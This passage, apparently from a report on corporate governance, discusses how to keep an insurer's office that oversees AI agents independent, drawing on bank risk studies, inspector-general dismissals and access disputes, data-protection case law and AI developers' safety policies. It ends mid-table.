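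Problems start when a firm gives the committee a copy of the findings but leaves the overseer's pay and appraisal with the executive. The overseer then reports to both on paper but in practice answers to the executive. As Moore and colleagues point out in their work on accountability, people drift towards the known views of a powerful person who will judge them, and a committee that meets four times a year can't match the influence of an executive who writes the appraisal.

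Even a well-designed double reporting line can fail, because each recipient may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. An executive who sees drafts first can also negotiate the wording with the overseer before the committee reads it. Sending both recipients the same document on the same day prevents this. The executive's objections can go in a separate note, as an agency head's comments do.

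### How compliance officers rate their position

Compliance officers have long argued about whom they should report to. According to 2024 figures from the recruiting firm BarkerGilmore, which Burke quotes, 53% of chief compliance officers at public companies reported to the general counsel, 30% to the chief executive and 1% to the board. At private companies, 43% reported to the general counsel and 43% to the chief executive.

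Compliance officers who report to the legal department are the least satisfied with their position. *Half of Compliance Officers Have Anxiety* (Gaskin, 2025) describes a survey of more than 300 compliance professionals by the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. According to Burke, 27% of officers under legal called their reporting structure ineffective, more than double the rate for any other arrangement. One respondent said that in a dispute, "Legal wins by default." Officers who reported to the chief executive or the board were the most satisfied.

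The survey also found that 31% of respondents who thought their reporting structure effective reported high job-related stress, against 60% of those who thought it ineffective. Gaskin's article suggests that the structure may be causing the stress. That is possible, but each respondent supplied both answers, and someone who is exhausted or quarrelling with the boss will probably rate the structure lower too.

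Self-reports are weak evidence of whether bad news gets through, because an officer can't count the violations that nobody found. People also chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. Compliance officers also have a professional interest in the answer, because a line to the chief executive brings status and often money. Among officers who report to legal, the survey does show that many feel overruled, but only slightly more than a quarter called the arrangement ineffective.

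### Evidence from banks

Researchers can compare banks' losses with their risk officers' reporting lines, which gives better evidence than opinions. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. They had detailed risk management data on 85 mostly large banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. Seven of these banks had a chief risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive.

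After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, Aebi and colleagues estimated that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at the seven banks, and about 28 points lower at the six, than at banks with neither arrangement. With only thirteen banks in the two groups, one or two with unusual luck could account for much of the gap. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that some unmeasured trait could explain both the reporting line and the returns. A cautious bank, for example, might choose a reporting line to the board and also buy fewer risky assets.

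Their figures also suggest that it matters how often a board committee meets. Having a risk committee went with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting it held in 2006 went with returns nearly 5 points higher. Taken literally, this means that a bank with a risk committee did better than one without only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average was about four. Only about 20 of the banks had a risk committee, so the exact break-even point means little. But a committee that rarely meets is a poor place to send an overseer's findings, whatever its place on the organization chart.

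In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; journal version 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli followed 72 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index from six facts about each bank: whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The index measures the risk officer's standing and the board's attention to risk, but not whom the risk officer reports to, although people often cite the study in support of a reporting line.

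They measured risk as a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days, which came to 4.7% a day. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with a 5% to 13% smaller loss the following year, or roughly a quarter to two-thirds of a percentage point. The larger estimate compares each bank with itself over time, so a lasting trait such as a cautious culture can't explain it. But a change in attitude could explain it, since a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes were unlikely to explain the whole result, though they consider the two explanations very hard to separate.

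A law that forces banks to change allows a cleaner comparison. After the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee, and those above $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. The deadline was 1 January 2015, according to Drexel LeBow, a business school. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compares changes in risk at banks that had to add a committee or officer with changes at banks that already had them. The researchers left out the years between the law and each bank's compliance (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They conclude that neither a risk committee nor a chief risk officer had any causal effect on bank risk.

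The result also bears on reporting lines. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* notes that the proposed rules had the chief risk officer report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and the final rule kept this. So the largest banks adopted this dual reporting line along with the post, and the study still detected no benefit. Banks may have complied only on paper. Ellul and Yerramilli had already suggested that banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors while traders and executives keep the real power. Some banks may also have had people doing the same work under other titles.

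In a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Lone studied 120 US banks between 2004 and 2018 and found lower risk where a female chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. The finding covers only women in the post, so it is weak support for a general rule about reporting to the board. The Dodd-Frank study deserves more weight than the correlations, and it suggests that a firm shouldn't expect much from adding a reporting line to the board if it changes nothing else.

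### Higher rank and more bribery cases

A study of compliance officers seems to point the other way. In *To control or to compromise*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2021) found that companies with a higher-ranking chief compliance officer were more likely to violate the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids American organisations to bribe foreign officials. They suggest that promotion makes the officer a partner in more aggressive policies, which they call a "compromise" instead of a "control".

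That reading fits what is known about capture. A promoted officer joins the management team, probably receives more shares, and spends more time with the people whose deals need checking. But violations could also lead to promotions. Boozang and Glynn report that when the inspector general of the US health department settles with a drug or device company, the agreement consistently separates compliance from the legal department and requires compliance to report to the chief executive and board. Companies that have broken the law therefore end up with more prominent compliance officers. If bribery settlements have a similar effect, researchers would find senior officers at offending companies even if they all arrived after the offence.

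This explanation is limited, because Liu and colleagues also found that companies with higher-ranking compliance officers paid more for their outside audits even when there had been no violation to prompt a promotion. Liu and colleagues infer that auditors see a risk in the promotion itself. A simpler possibility is that auditors charge more to companies with complicated business in corrupt countries, and that these companies also want a senior compliance officer. Ellul and Yerramilli describe the same logic at banks, where those that intend to take more risk may also choose stronger controls.

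This could distort the comparison. Suppose senior officers reduce violations wherever they work, but companies in risky markets are much more likely to appoint them.

| | Violations with a senior officer | Violations with a junior officer |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in risky markets | 49 of 700 (7%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Companies in safe markets | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All companies | 51 of 900 (5.7%) | 46 of 1,100 (4.2%) |

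Companies with senior officers look worse overall, even though the officers help in both markets. Adjusting for company size or foreign sales would reduce this distortion only to the extent that those figures reflect actual exposure to bribery.

Researchers can count only the violations that come to light, so the count could also rise because a senior officer uncovers more of them and persuades the company to admit them. Likewise, if the insurer strengthens its oversight office, the number of recorded AI agent errors will probably rise in the first year. A board that treats this rise as a failure will discourage the office from looking for errors.

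To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether each promotion came before or after the bribes, which often precede the enforcement case by years. Without that information, the association is a reason to doubt that a more senior title is a safeguard, but not a good reason to keep compliance officers junior. Aebi and colleagues' findings support the same doubt, because banks with the chief risk officer on the executive board had no better share returns in the crisis than the other banks they studied.

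### The case for the board, and its limits

Some argue that the overseer should report to the board because any executive may one day be the subject of a finding. An overseer who reports to the chief executive can check the claims department well enough, but can hardly report that the chief executive is ignoring the results. The strongest version of this view holds that the board should hire the overseer, receive the findings and be the only body that can dismiss the overseer. If the board only receives the findings, management keeps the power to hire and dismiss.

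US authorities lean this way but do not require it. In 2003 the health department's inspector general told drug manufacturers that it was generally not advisable to place compliance under the general counsel or the chief financial officer, and that the compliance officer should have direct access to the chief executive and the board. Boozang and Glynn quote a stricter position on health care providers, that the compliance officer should not be subordinate to the legal department "in any manner". The Justice Department's guidance on judging compliance programmes, updated in September 2024, prescribes no single structure. It tells prosecutors to ask whether compliance staff have a direct line to the board or its audit committee, whether senior managers sit in on their meetings, and who decides the staff's pay.

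Boozang and Glynn conclude that a compliance officer's independence matters more than the officer's place on the organization chart. They consider separating compliance from legal neither necessary nor sufficient for independence, but think it makes independence more likely. They put most weight on whether the chief executive and board want an independent officer. That is sensible, but it is of limited use to firms whose chief executive doesn't want one, and those firms most need a formal rule.

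The main practical objection to reporting to the board is that directors are too far from daily work. The risk committees in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample met about five times a year. The insurer's agents close 8,000 claims a day, so they would make roughly half a million decisions between quarterly meetings. An office that works only for the board may also hear less from the claims department, where handlers mention odd cases informally and managers can correct small faults without a written record. Claims staff will soon stop being candid if every minor error goes to the directors.

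Directors may also be unable to judge what the overseer tells them. In about 69% of Ellul and Yerramilli's yearly observations, no independent director on the bank's risk committee had worked in finance, and committees that understand AI agents are unlikely to be more common. Recruiting experts might not be enough. In some of Aebi and colleagues' estimates, banks with more directors from finance did worse in the financial crisis, perhaps because knowledgeable directors had encouraged profitable risks. An expert who admires AI agents could likewise encourage risky uses of them.

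Part of this difficulty goes away if overseers report results instead of mechanisms. A director needs no technical training to understand that the insurer wrongly refused 45 of 300 customers. Judging whether a new version of the model has made wrongful refusals more likely is harder, but the committee can hire its own adviser for that, someone the technology chief didn't choose.

The insurer could reasonably leave day-to-day supervision with an executive outside the claims and technology departments and give everything else to a committee of non-executive directors. The committee would appoint the head of oversight, set the head's pay and write the head's appraisal. It would read the findings as the office wrote them, with the claims director's reply attached, and spend part of each meeting alone with the head. The head could phone the committee's chair between meetings. The office would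 report small faults straight to the claims department, and the committee would see how many there were and how many remained open.

A firm the size of PocketOS can't copy this, because its founder may be the deploying manager, technology chief and chief executive at once. At most, it can also send findings to someone else, such as an investor or an outside adviser who doesn't depend on the founder for income.

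### Where AI developers stand

Companies that build AI agents face the same choice with higher stakes. Schuett proposes that they set up an internal audit team under a chief audit executive, who would ideally report to the board's audit committee and keep senior management informed. He warns that a head of research whose career would benefit from releasing a model may play down its dangers to the board. Under his plan, the chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive would tell it how far to trust that assessment.

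Schuett suggests starting an internal audit team with the chief audit executive and two full-time staff, and growing it to between three and five over two years. In a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 86% agreed that developers should have such a team. The survey measured support for the idea rather than its effectiveness, and Schuett acknowledges that the case rests largely on plausibility. He also expects friction, because an auditor who finds a flaw in a risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months.

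The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to make someone responsible for assurance, meaning an independent check on whether the company's risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. That person reports the results to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body. The code mentions a chief audit executive or a head of internal audit as suitable for the role.

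Few developers had promised anything of the kind in their safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The table shows the internal audit scores beside those for having an executive risk officer and a board committee that oversees risk.

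| Developer | Internal audit | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Amazon, Magic, Meta, NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

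A zero means that the company's safety policy gives auditors no part in checking AI risks. The company may still have auditors. Schuett found from company filings that Meta and NVIDIA appeared to have internal audit teams, as most listed companies do. Stelling and colleagues stress that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest. They also note that California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy, which gives companies a reason to promise less than they actually do.

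The policies also show who is told first about dangerous results. At Amazon, the team that tests a model reports such a result to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of developing models, who is the executive with the most to lose from a delay. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which can decide without the group's recommendation. A committee of the board can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train and release models and also oversees compliance with the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this person makes the decisions or challenges them, and someone who does both is partly checking their own work.

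Some of these policies have changed since. In the 2026 revision of their review, Stelling and colleagues mention that Anthropic had issued a third version of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained publicly, at length, why it did so. The Anthropic row may therefore be out of date. Google DeepMind's previous policy named three internal councils that could review its decisions. The current one replaces them with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who that is.

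## Protection against dismissal

Even if an overseer at the insurer can send findings to a committee of non-executive directors, the claims director could persuade the chief executive to sack that overseer. The threat of dismissal discourages overseers from criticising even if nobody carries it out, because they remember colleagues who left soon after a critical report. Tenure protection means rules that limit who may remove an overseer, when and for what reasons.

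### Six devices and the threats they meet

A fixed term protects an overseer from a new chief executive who wants to bring in their own people, but only if the firm also restricts removal before the term ends. If the term is renewable, the overseer will spend its last year hoping to please whoever decides on renewal, so a single, longer term is safer.

If only the board can remove the overseer, an executive who resents a finding cannot do so. Similarly, under EU banking law, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. Such a rule does not protect the overseer from a board that dislikes the findings.

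A firm could also dismiss an overseer by announcing that it has lost confidence in them. To guard against this, the firm can agree to remove the overseer only for stated cause. It lists acceptable reasons in advance, such as misconduct, neglect of duty or incapacity, and has to show that one of them applies. The inspector general of the US Postal Service has all of these protections. The term is seven years, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which does nonpartisan research for Congress, the inspector general can be removed only for cause and with the agreement of seven of the nine governors.

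Requiring advance notice with written reasons guards against an overseer being removed suddenly in the middle of an investigation. It gives other people time to object and the office time to hand over its work, but the firm can still remove the overseer. Severance pay eases the overseer's fear of losing an income. It protects the office less, since a rich firm can pay the overseer off and appoint someone more lenient.

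Finally, a firm can limit its own power to move the overseer or abolish the post. Without such a limit, an executive can transfer the overseer to another department without ending their contract, or close the office to save money.

The earlier example shows how much some of these measures might be worth. The overseer faced an expected cost of $45,000 from retaliation, and cutting it to $7,500 made reporting worthwhile once the insurer had also introduced second checks and limited favours. Suppose the whole $45,000 came from a 0.3 chance that a critical report gets the overseer dismissed, with a loss of $150,000, one year's salary. With the other two changes in place, silence has an expected penalty of $50,000 and brings favours worth $25,000, so the overseer reports if the expected cost of dismissal is no more than $25,000.

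| Protection | Chance of dismissal | Loss if dismissed | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | $150,000 | $45,000 | Silence |
| 30 days' paid notice | 0.3 | $137,500 | $41,250 | Silence |
| Six months' severance | 0.3 | $75,000 | $22,500 | Report |
| Removal only for cause | 0.1 | $150,000 | $15,000 | Report |
| Severance and cause | 0.1 | $75,000 | $7,500 | Report |

These figures are also invented, and the drop from 0.3 to 0.1 assumes that somebody enforces the cause requirement. Severance alone leaves a margin of only $2,500, which is too small to rely on. The extra month's pay from a notice requirement adds very little protection. Notice can help more if having to give reasons in public makes the firm reconsider the dismissal, and US law has relied mainly on that hope to protect inspectors general.

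### Notice and reasons for inspectors general

The President may remove an inspector general for any reason but must tell Congress what it is. This gives inspectors general more protection than at-will employees but less than officials who can be removed only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) traces how the rule developed. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on his first day in office in 1981. He later renominated five of them, which calmed Congress, but the chairman of the responsible House subcommittee thought that treating inspectors general like political appointees who leave with each administration had done serious damage. Until 2025, later presidents kept the inspectors general they inherited.

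Congress added a 30-day notice period in 2008, but the President could still give little explanation for a removal. At least one federal court accepted a notice in which the President had told Congress only that he had lost confidence in the official. In spring 2020 President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, and Steve Linick, the inspector general at the State Department. He gave advance notice both times and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, explained that he no longer had confidence in them. A bipartisan group of senators objected that this explanation was not enough.

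Acting inspectors general had even less protection. In April 2020 Trump replaced Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, who was due to oversee about $2 trillion of pandemic spending. A month later Trump made Howard Elliott acting inspector general of the Transportation Department while Elliott was running the department's pipeline regulator.

In December 2022 Congress tightened the rule. The President must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal. He generally can't put an inspector general on leave during the notice period, since that would defeat the purpose of the notice, unless he finds that the person poses a threat to staff, property or the government's interests. When a post is vacant, the deputy takes over by default. The President may choose someone else, but only from an inspector general's office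 and with 30 days' notice. Within 15 days of a removal, the acting head must tell Congress what the office was working on, so that an awkward investigation can't be dropped without Congress knowing about it.

### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". CBS News counts 17 people, while senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, counted 18 offices in a letter of protest. Congress had received no notice or reasons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that the agencies then cut off the inspectors general's access to devices, networks and buildings.

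Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the President had broken the Inspector General Act, but refused to reinstate them. The President could have removed them again 30 days after sending Congress a proper notice, and she held that losing those 30 days in office was not the irreparable harm an injunction requires, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports. She left the decision on back pay for later.

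A notice rule gives little protection if the only remedy a court offers for breaking it is the missing notice. Removals also continued in October 2025, when Trump removed another Senate-confirmed inspector general without following the procedure, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank. Early the next month he replaced the acting inspector general at the housing finance regulator, reportedly because that official had tried to give information to Congress and prosecutors. In July, René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, had been replaced after telling Congress that the department was delaying and refusing access to information. Government Executive (2026) reports the order of events, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove it.

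Late in 2026 the law was still in force and the fired officials had not been reinstated. The judge had paused their case to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in that case that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal without cause. In July the judge told both sides to prepare for a decision without a trial. The Supreme Court's ruling makes it harder to predict whether courts would uphold stronger protection for inspectors general. Garvey's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021) had concluded that Congress could probably require cause for removing most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court based its decision on the President's control of executive power, but didn't settle whether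 Congress may protect lower-ranking officers appointed by agency heads.

Trump has been filling the inspector general posts. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had been senior adviser to the department's secretary. Broadwater (2026) reports in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* that some of the new appointees have overtly political backgrounds and have looked for fraud in state governments instead of in their own agencies. In early December 2026, three Senate committees took up six more nominees in one week, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* judges that the President has brought inspectors general largely, but not entirely, under his control, and blames Congress for much of this.

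Output has fallen as well. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, found that the offices in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than they averaged in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Fear of dismissal may be one cause, but the administration had also cut the offices' funding, and a government shutdown took up 43 days of that half-year.

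The constitutional doctrines that limit how far Congress can protect officials from removal don't stop a private firm's board from promising by contract to remove the head of oversight only for cause. But a board can ignore its own procedure, and a court may then award the overseer money instead of reinstatement. The contract should therefore state what the firm owes if it skips a step, and this should be more than the pay for the notice period.

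### Acting heads

A firm can avoid tenure protection by leaving the post vacant and letting a temporary head run the office. Vacancies are common among inspectors general. Between 2007 and 2016, 53 of 64 offices had at least one, and the total time without a permanent head ranged from about two weeks to six years.

For *Inspectors General* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed nine acting inspectors general and a random sample of employees from offices where the top post had been vacant for more than a year. It asked how having an acting head affected the office. At least eight of the nine acting heads saw no effect on how the office planned and carried out its work. Among employees, 49% to 69% saw no effect, depending on the question, and 8% to 24% saw a negative one. About 16% thought that having an acting head made it harder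 to get documents on time. A larger share, about 36%, reported a negative effect on morale.

GAO also surveyed permanent inspectors general, and 50 of the 52 replied. Most didn't think acting inspectors general were inherently less independent, but a similar majority said acting inspectors general appeared less independent, especially when applying for the permanent job.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, takes a harsher view in *Watching the Watchdogs*. It asks how an acting head can stand up to senior officials while "auditioning" for a job on which those officials will be consulted. Lynne Halbrooks, the acting head at the Defense Department, wanted the permanent post when her office released a report on leaks to the makers of the film *Zero Dark Thirty*. An earlier draft had found that Leon Panetta, by then a former defense secretary, disclosed top secret information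 while he ran the CIA, but the released version left him out. Harold Geisel, the acting head at the State Department, once emailed a senior manager to ask whether he should "call off the inspection" or the audit.

POGO chose its cases because they had gone wrong, so they can't show how often acting heads give in to pressure. One of them can also be interpreted more charitably. Mary Kendall ran the Interior Department's office for years while hoping for the permanent post, and congressional staff accused her of softening a report. She replied that working constructively with managers had put her office in a better position to investigate. GAO's survey evidence is also limited, because GAO asked acting heads to judge their own work, and an employee can't easily notice an investigation that the head decided not to open. The survey is good evidence that ordinary audits continue under an acting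 head, but much weaker evidence about the few reports that could embarrass the people who will choose the permanent head.

Where the acting head comes from probably matters more than the fact that the appointment is temporary. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2020) warns about managers who run the inspector general's office while keeping another post in the agency. They may have to review decisions they helped to make, and they gain access to the names of employees who reported problems in confidence. If the insurer's head of oversight resigned and the claims department's deputy director filled in for six months, claims handlers who had spoken to the office would have good reason to worry.

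### Formal rules and actual independence

Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, tested whether the legal protections keep politics out of the offices' work. They counted the audits and closed investigations that 54 offices reported between April 2005 and September 2015. If the protections worked fully, these numbers should not have changed when the presidency, the majority in Congress or the leadership of the agency did.

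The offices' productivity varied with who was President and with how close the office stood to him, though audits and investigations followed different patterns. Kempf and Cabrera found no evidence that anyone had directed the offices' work, and a new President also brings new programmes that need auditing. Still, the same statute covered these offices throughout, so its wording can't be the only thing that determines how much they do.

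Offices led by Senate-confirmed presidential appointees produced more reports than offices led by the agency's own appointees. That fits the argument that the people under review shouldn't choose who reviews them. But presidential appointees mostly work in the largest departments, which have more to audit, and a count of reports doesn't measure whether they challenged the agency's leaders or covered trivial matters.

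### Data protection officers

Inspectors general serve governments, but since 2018 the European Union has protected a similar role inside private firms, that of the data protection officer. The officer advises an organisation on privacy law and monitors whether it complies. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management and forbids the organisation to dismiss or penalise officers for performing their tasks.

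This protection depends on the reason for the dismissal, which the employer states. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, less than six months after appointing her, saying it was restructuring and would outsource the work. Article 38 alone might not have protected her. But German law allows firms that must have a data protection officer to dismiss that person only for just cause, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. The German courts held that the restructuring wasn't a just cause.

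Leistritz argued that EU law left no room for such a strict national rule. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, but held that national protection must not undermine the aims of the GDPR. It would do so if it prevented a firm from removing an officer who lacked the necessary professional qualities or failed to do the job properly.

The Court applied the same limit in *X-FAB Dresden* in 2023. The company had removed its data protection officer because it considered the role incompatible with his position as chair of the works council, which represents employees. The Court held that a conflict of interest exists when an officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, since the officer would be checking their own decisions. It left the German courts to decide whether the facts showed such a conflict, and Germany's Federal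 Labour Court later upheld the removal.

The judgments show that a rule can forbid using a convenient restructuring to dismiss an officer and still allow a firm to remove someone who is unfit or has a conflict of interest. They don't show whether officers with this protection report more bad news. German law also protects the officer's employment for a year after the role ends, which guards against delayed retaliation. Leistritz is probably the more useful case for an overseer of AI agents, because firms in this field reorganise often and could easily use that as an excuse for dismissal.

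### Closing the office

Since 2024, AI companies have broken up several safety or ethics teams. In January 2024, *Wired* reported that Google had split up the team that reviewed new AI products against the company's published principles, and moved most of its members to another department. In May, after both leaders of its Superalignment team resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team, which researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year earlier, the company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and in February 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team.

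Not all of these were attacks on internal oversight. Only Google's team had the regular job of checking the company's products. The companies said the work would continue elsewhere, most of the staff moved to other teams, and the head of AGI Readiness said he was leaving largely to do research and speak more freely. Some of the changes may have been sensible, but outsiders can't tell, because no rule required the companies to explain them to anyone else. Moving reviewers into a larger department also changes who appraises them, even if their salaries and tasks stay the same.

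The US government has used money in a comparable way. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains the offices' staff, hosts many of their websites and hotlines, and investigates complaints against inspectors general. In autumn 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funding, although the money was available, and the council could not operate, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, an analysis by the advocacy group CREW. The decision did not require notice because no inspector general lost a job through it. In POGO's *Former IGs to Congress*, fifteen former inspectors general have since opposed a bill that would abolish the council and move control of oversight into the President's office.

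The Inspector General Act treats an inspector general's transfer to another post or place like a removal. A firm can extend this protection to its whole oversight office by requiring the same vote and written reasons for closing the office, merging it with another department or cutting its staff by more than a fifth as for dismissing its head. The executive then gains little by acting against the office instead of its head.

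### When the watchdog is the problem

Protection can also keep a bad overseer in place. *The inspectors general have a circle of unaccountability*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, welcomed the firings of January 2025 as a first step towards accountability. It also criticised the council and its Integrity Committee, through which inspectors general police each other. There is some basis for its complaint. POGO describes an acting inspector general at Homeland Security who was alleged to have made staff run his errands and help with his dissertation. It also describes a permanent inspector general at Commerce whose office, according to government lawyers, gave suspected whistleblowers undeserved bad appraisals. A head whom nobody can remove could do a lot of harm, particularly to junior staff.

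One reply is that removal for cause has sometimes worked. In March 2024 President Biden notified Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. The Integrity Committee had found credible evidence that Dickman treated staff abusively and tried to obstruct its investigation. Biden put him on leave at once, using the exception for people who pose a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024) suggests that findings from outside the White House may ease the suspicion that a President wants to silence an inspector general. Senator Chuck Grassley still thought Biden's explanation was inadequate.

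The other reply is peer review, in which one watchdog's office periodically examines the quality of another's audits. This can catch poor work that isn't misconduct. Its weakness is that the reviewers are colleagues who will be reviewed themselves. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO found flaws in the wider system for overseeing inspectors general in 2026. A firm with one small oversight office has no peers to call on, so it would have to pay an outside reviewer. The committee should choose the reviewer, because one who depends on the chief executive could supply a cause for dismissal on request.

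Mediocre overseers are the hardest to deal with. An overseer who writes vague reports and misses deadlines hasn't committed misconduct, but may be no use. A firm can include persistent poor work among the causes for removal if it sets the standards in advance and has someone independent apply them. A fixed term also helps, because the firm can wait for it to end. At worst, the firm has a few years of poor oversight, which seems acceptable if it keeps managers from deciding which overseers are mediocre.

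### Terms for the insurer

The insurer could give its head of oversight a single term of five years. Only the committee of non-executive directors could end it early, by a two-thirds vote, for misconduct, incapacity, a serious conflict of interest or persistent poor work confirmed by the outside reviewer. Disagreement with a finding or a general loss of confidence would not be grounds for dismissal. The full board would receive the reasons in writing 60 days beforehand, together with the head's reply.

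During those 60 days, the head should keep working and keep access to the agents' logs. If the committee believes the head might destroy evidence or harm staff, it can suspend access, but it should record why. Within 15 days of a removal, the deputy would give the committee a list of every open investigation. Otherwise, work on the water-damage file might stop without any of the directors noticing.

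The deputy would also serve as acting head, and nobody from claims or technology could stand in. The committee would have three months to fill the post. If the deputy applies for the permanent job, the committee should judge the application without asking the claims director for a reference.

The insurer would owe six months' severance unless the committee proves misconduct, and a full year's pay if the insurer skips any of these steps. The other overseers need simpler protection. Their head can dismiss them, but would need the committee's approval to dismiss an overseer who had signed a critical finding within the past year. The insurer should apply the same rule to transfers, because a transfer to the travel insurance desk would remove the overseer who found the 45 wrongly refused customers almost as effectively as a dismissal.

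## Access to records, systems and people

Access rights allow an overseer to see records, enter systems and question people without the permission of those under review. Without these rights, even a head of oversight who is hard to dismiss may learn very little. The insurer's office depends on the claims director's staff and the vendor for its list of the agents' systems and credentials, and neither has much reason to hurry. If the office has to ask a manager for evidence, a manager who wants to avoid scrutiny can delay or withhold it instead of trying to dismiss the head of oversight.

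### The Justice Department dispute

The Inspector General Act entitles an inspector general to "all records" and other material that the agency holds about the programmes under review. In 2010 lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, began to argue that the department's inspector general had no automatic right to grand jury testimony, wiretapped conversations or certain credit reports, because other laws restrict who may see them. The FBI started screening documents before releasing them, which delayed several reviews, including one of how the department had detained people as witnesses after the attacks of September 2001.

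The department's leaders gave permission in the disputed reviews, so the inspector general usually got the documents eventually. Michael Horowitz, who took the post in 2012, objected that he now depended on the consent of the people whose department he was reviewing. The Act already let the Attorney General block certain sensitive reviews, but only with written reasons that were sent to Congress. The FBI's screening could hold up a review without such notice. Similar disputes arose at other agencies, and 47 inspectors general complained to Congress in a joint letter in August 2014.

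The department referred the question to its own Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. More than a year later, in July 2015, the office concluded that the right to "all records" did not override the three secrecy laws, although exceptions in those laws would still let officials hand over the material for many reviews. Congress reversed this in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act. Inspectors general now have a right to timely access regardless of other laws, unless Congress has passed a law that names the inspector general and limits that access.

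For six years the department under review decided what the right of access meant, though the text of the right didn't change. A firm that promises its overseers "full access" has the same weakness if its general counsel decides what that means. The insurer's mandate should therefore specify who settles disputes over access and what happens in the meantime. For example, the office could receive any record it asks for within two working days unless an executive objects in writing. If one does, the chair of the non-executive committee would decide within a week, advised by a lawyer who doesn't work for the general counsel, and whoever holds the record would have to preserve it until then. Each quarter the office would also send the committee a list of every refusal and delay, since delays can do as much damage as refusals.

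A clear rule still needs someone willing to enforce it. The 2016 act was already in force when René Rocque complained to Congress about the Education Department's refusals.

### What an overseer of agents needs to see

An auditor of human work can learn a lot from files and conversations. But much of what an AI agent does leaves traces only in software, and those traces are usually split among several teams.

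| What the office needs | What it can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Which agents are running, who owns each one and which model version it uses |
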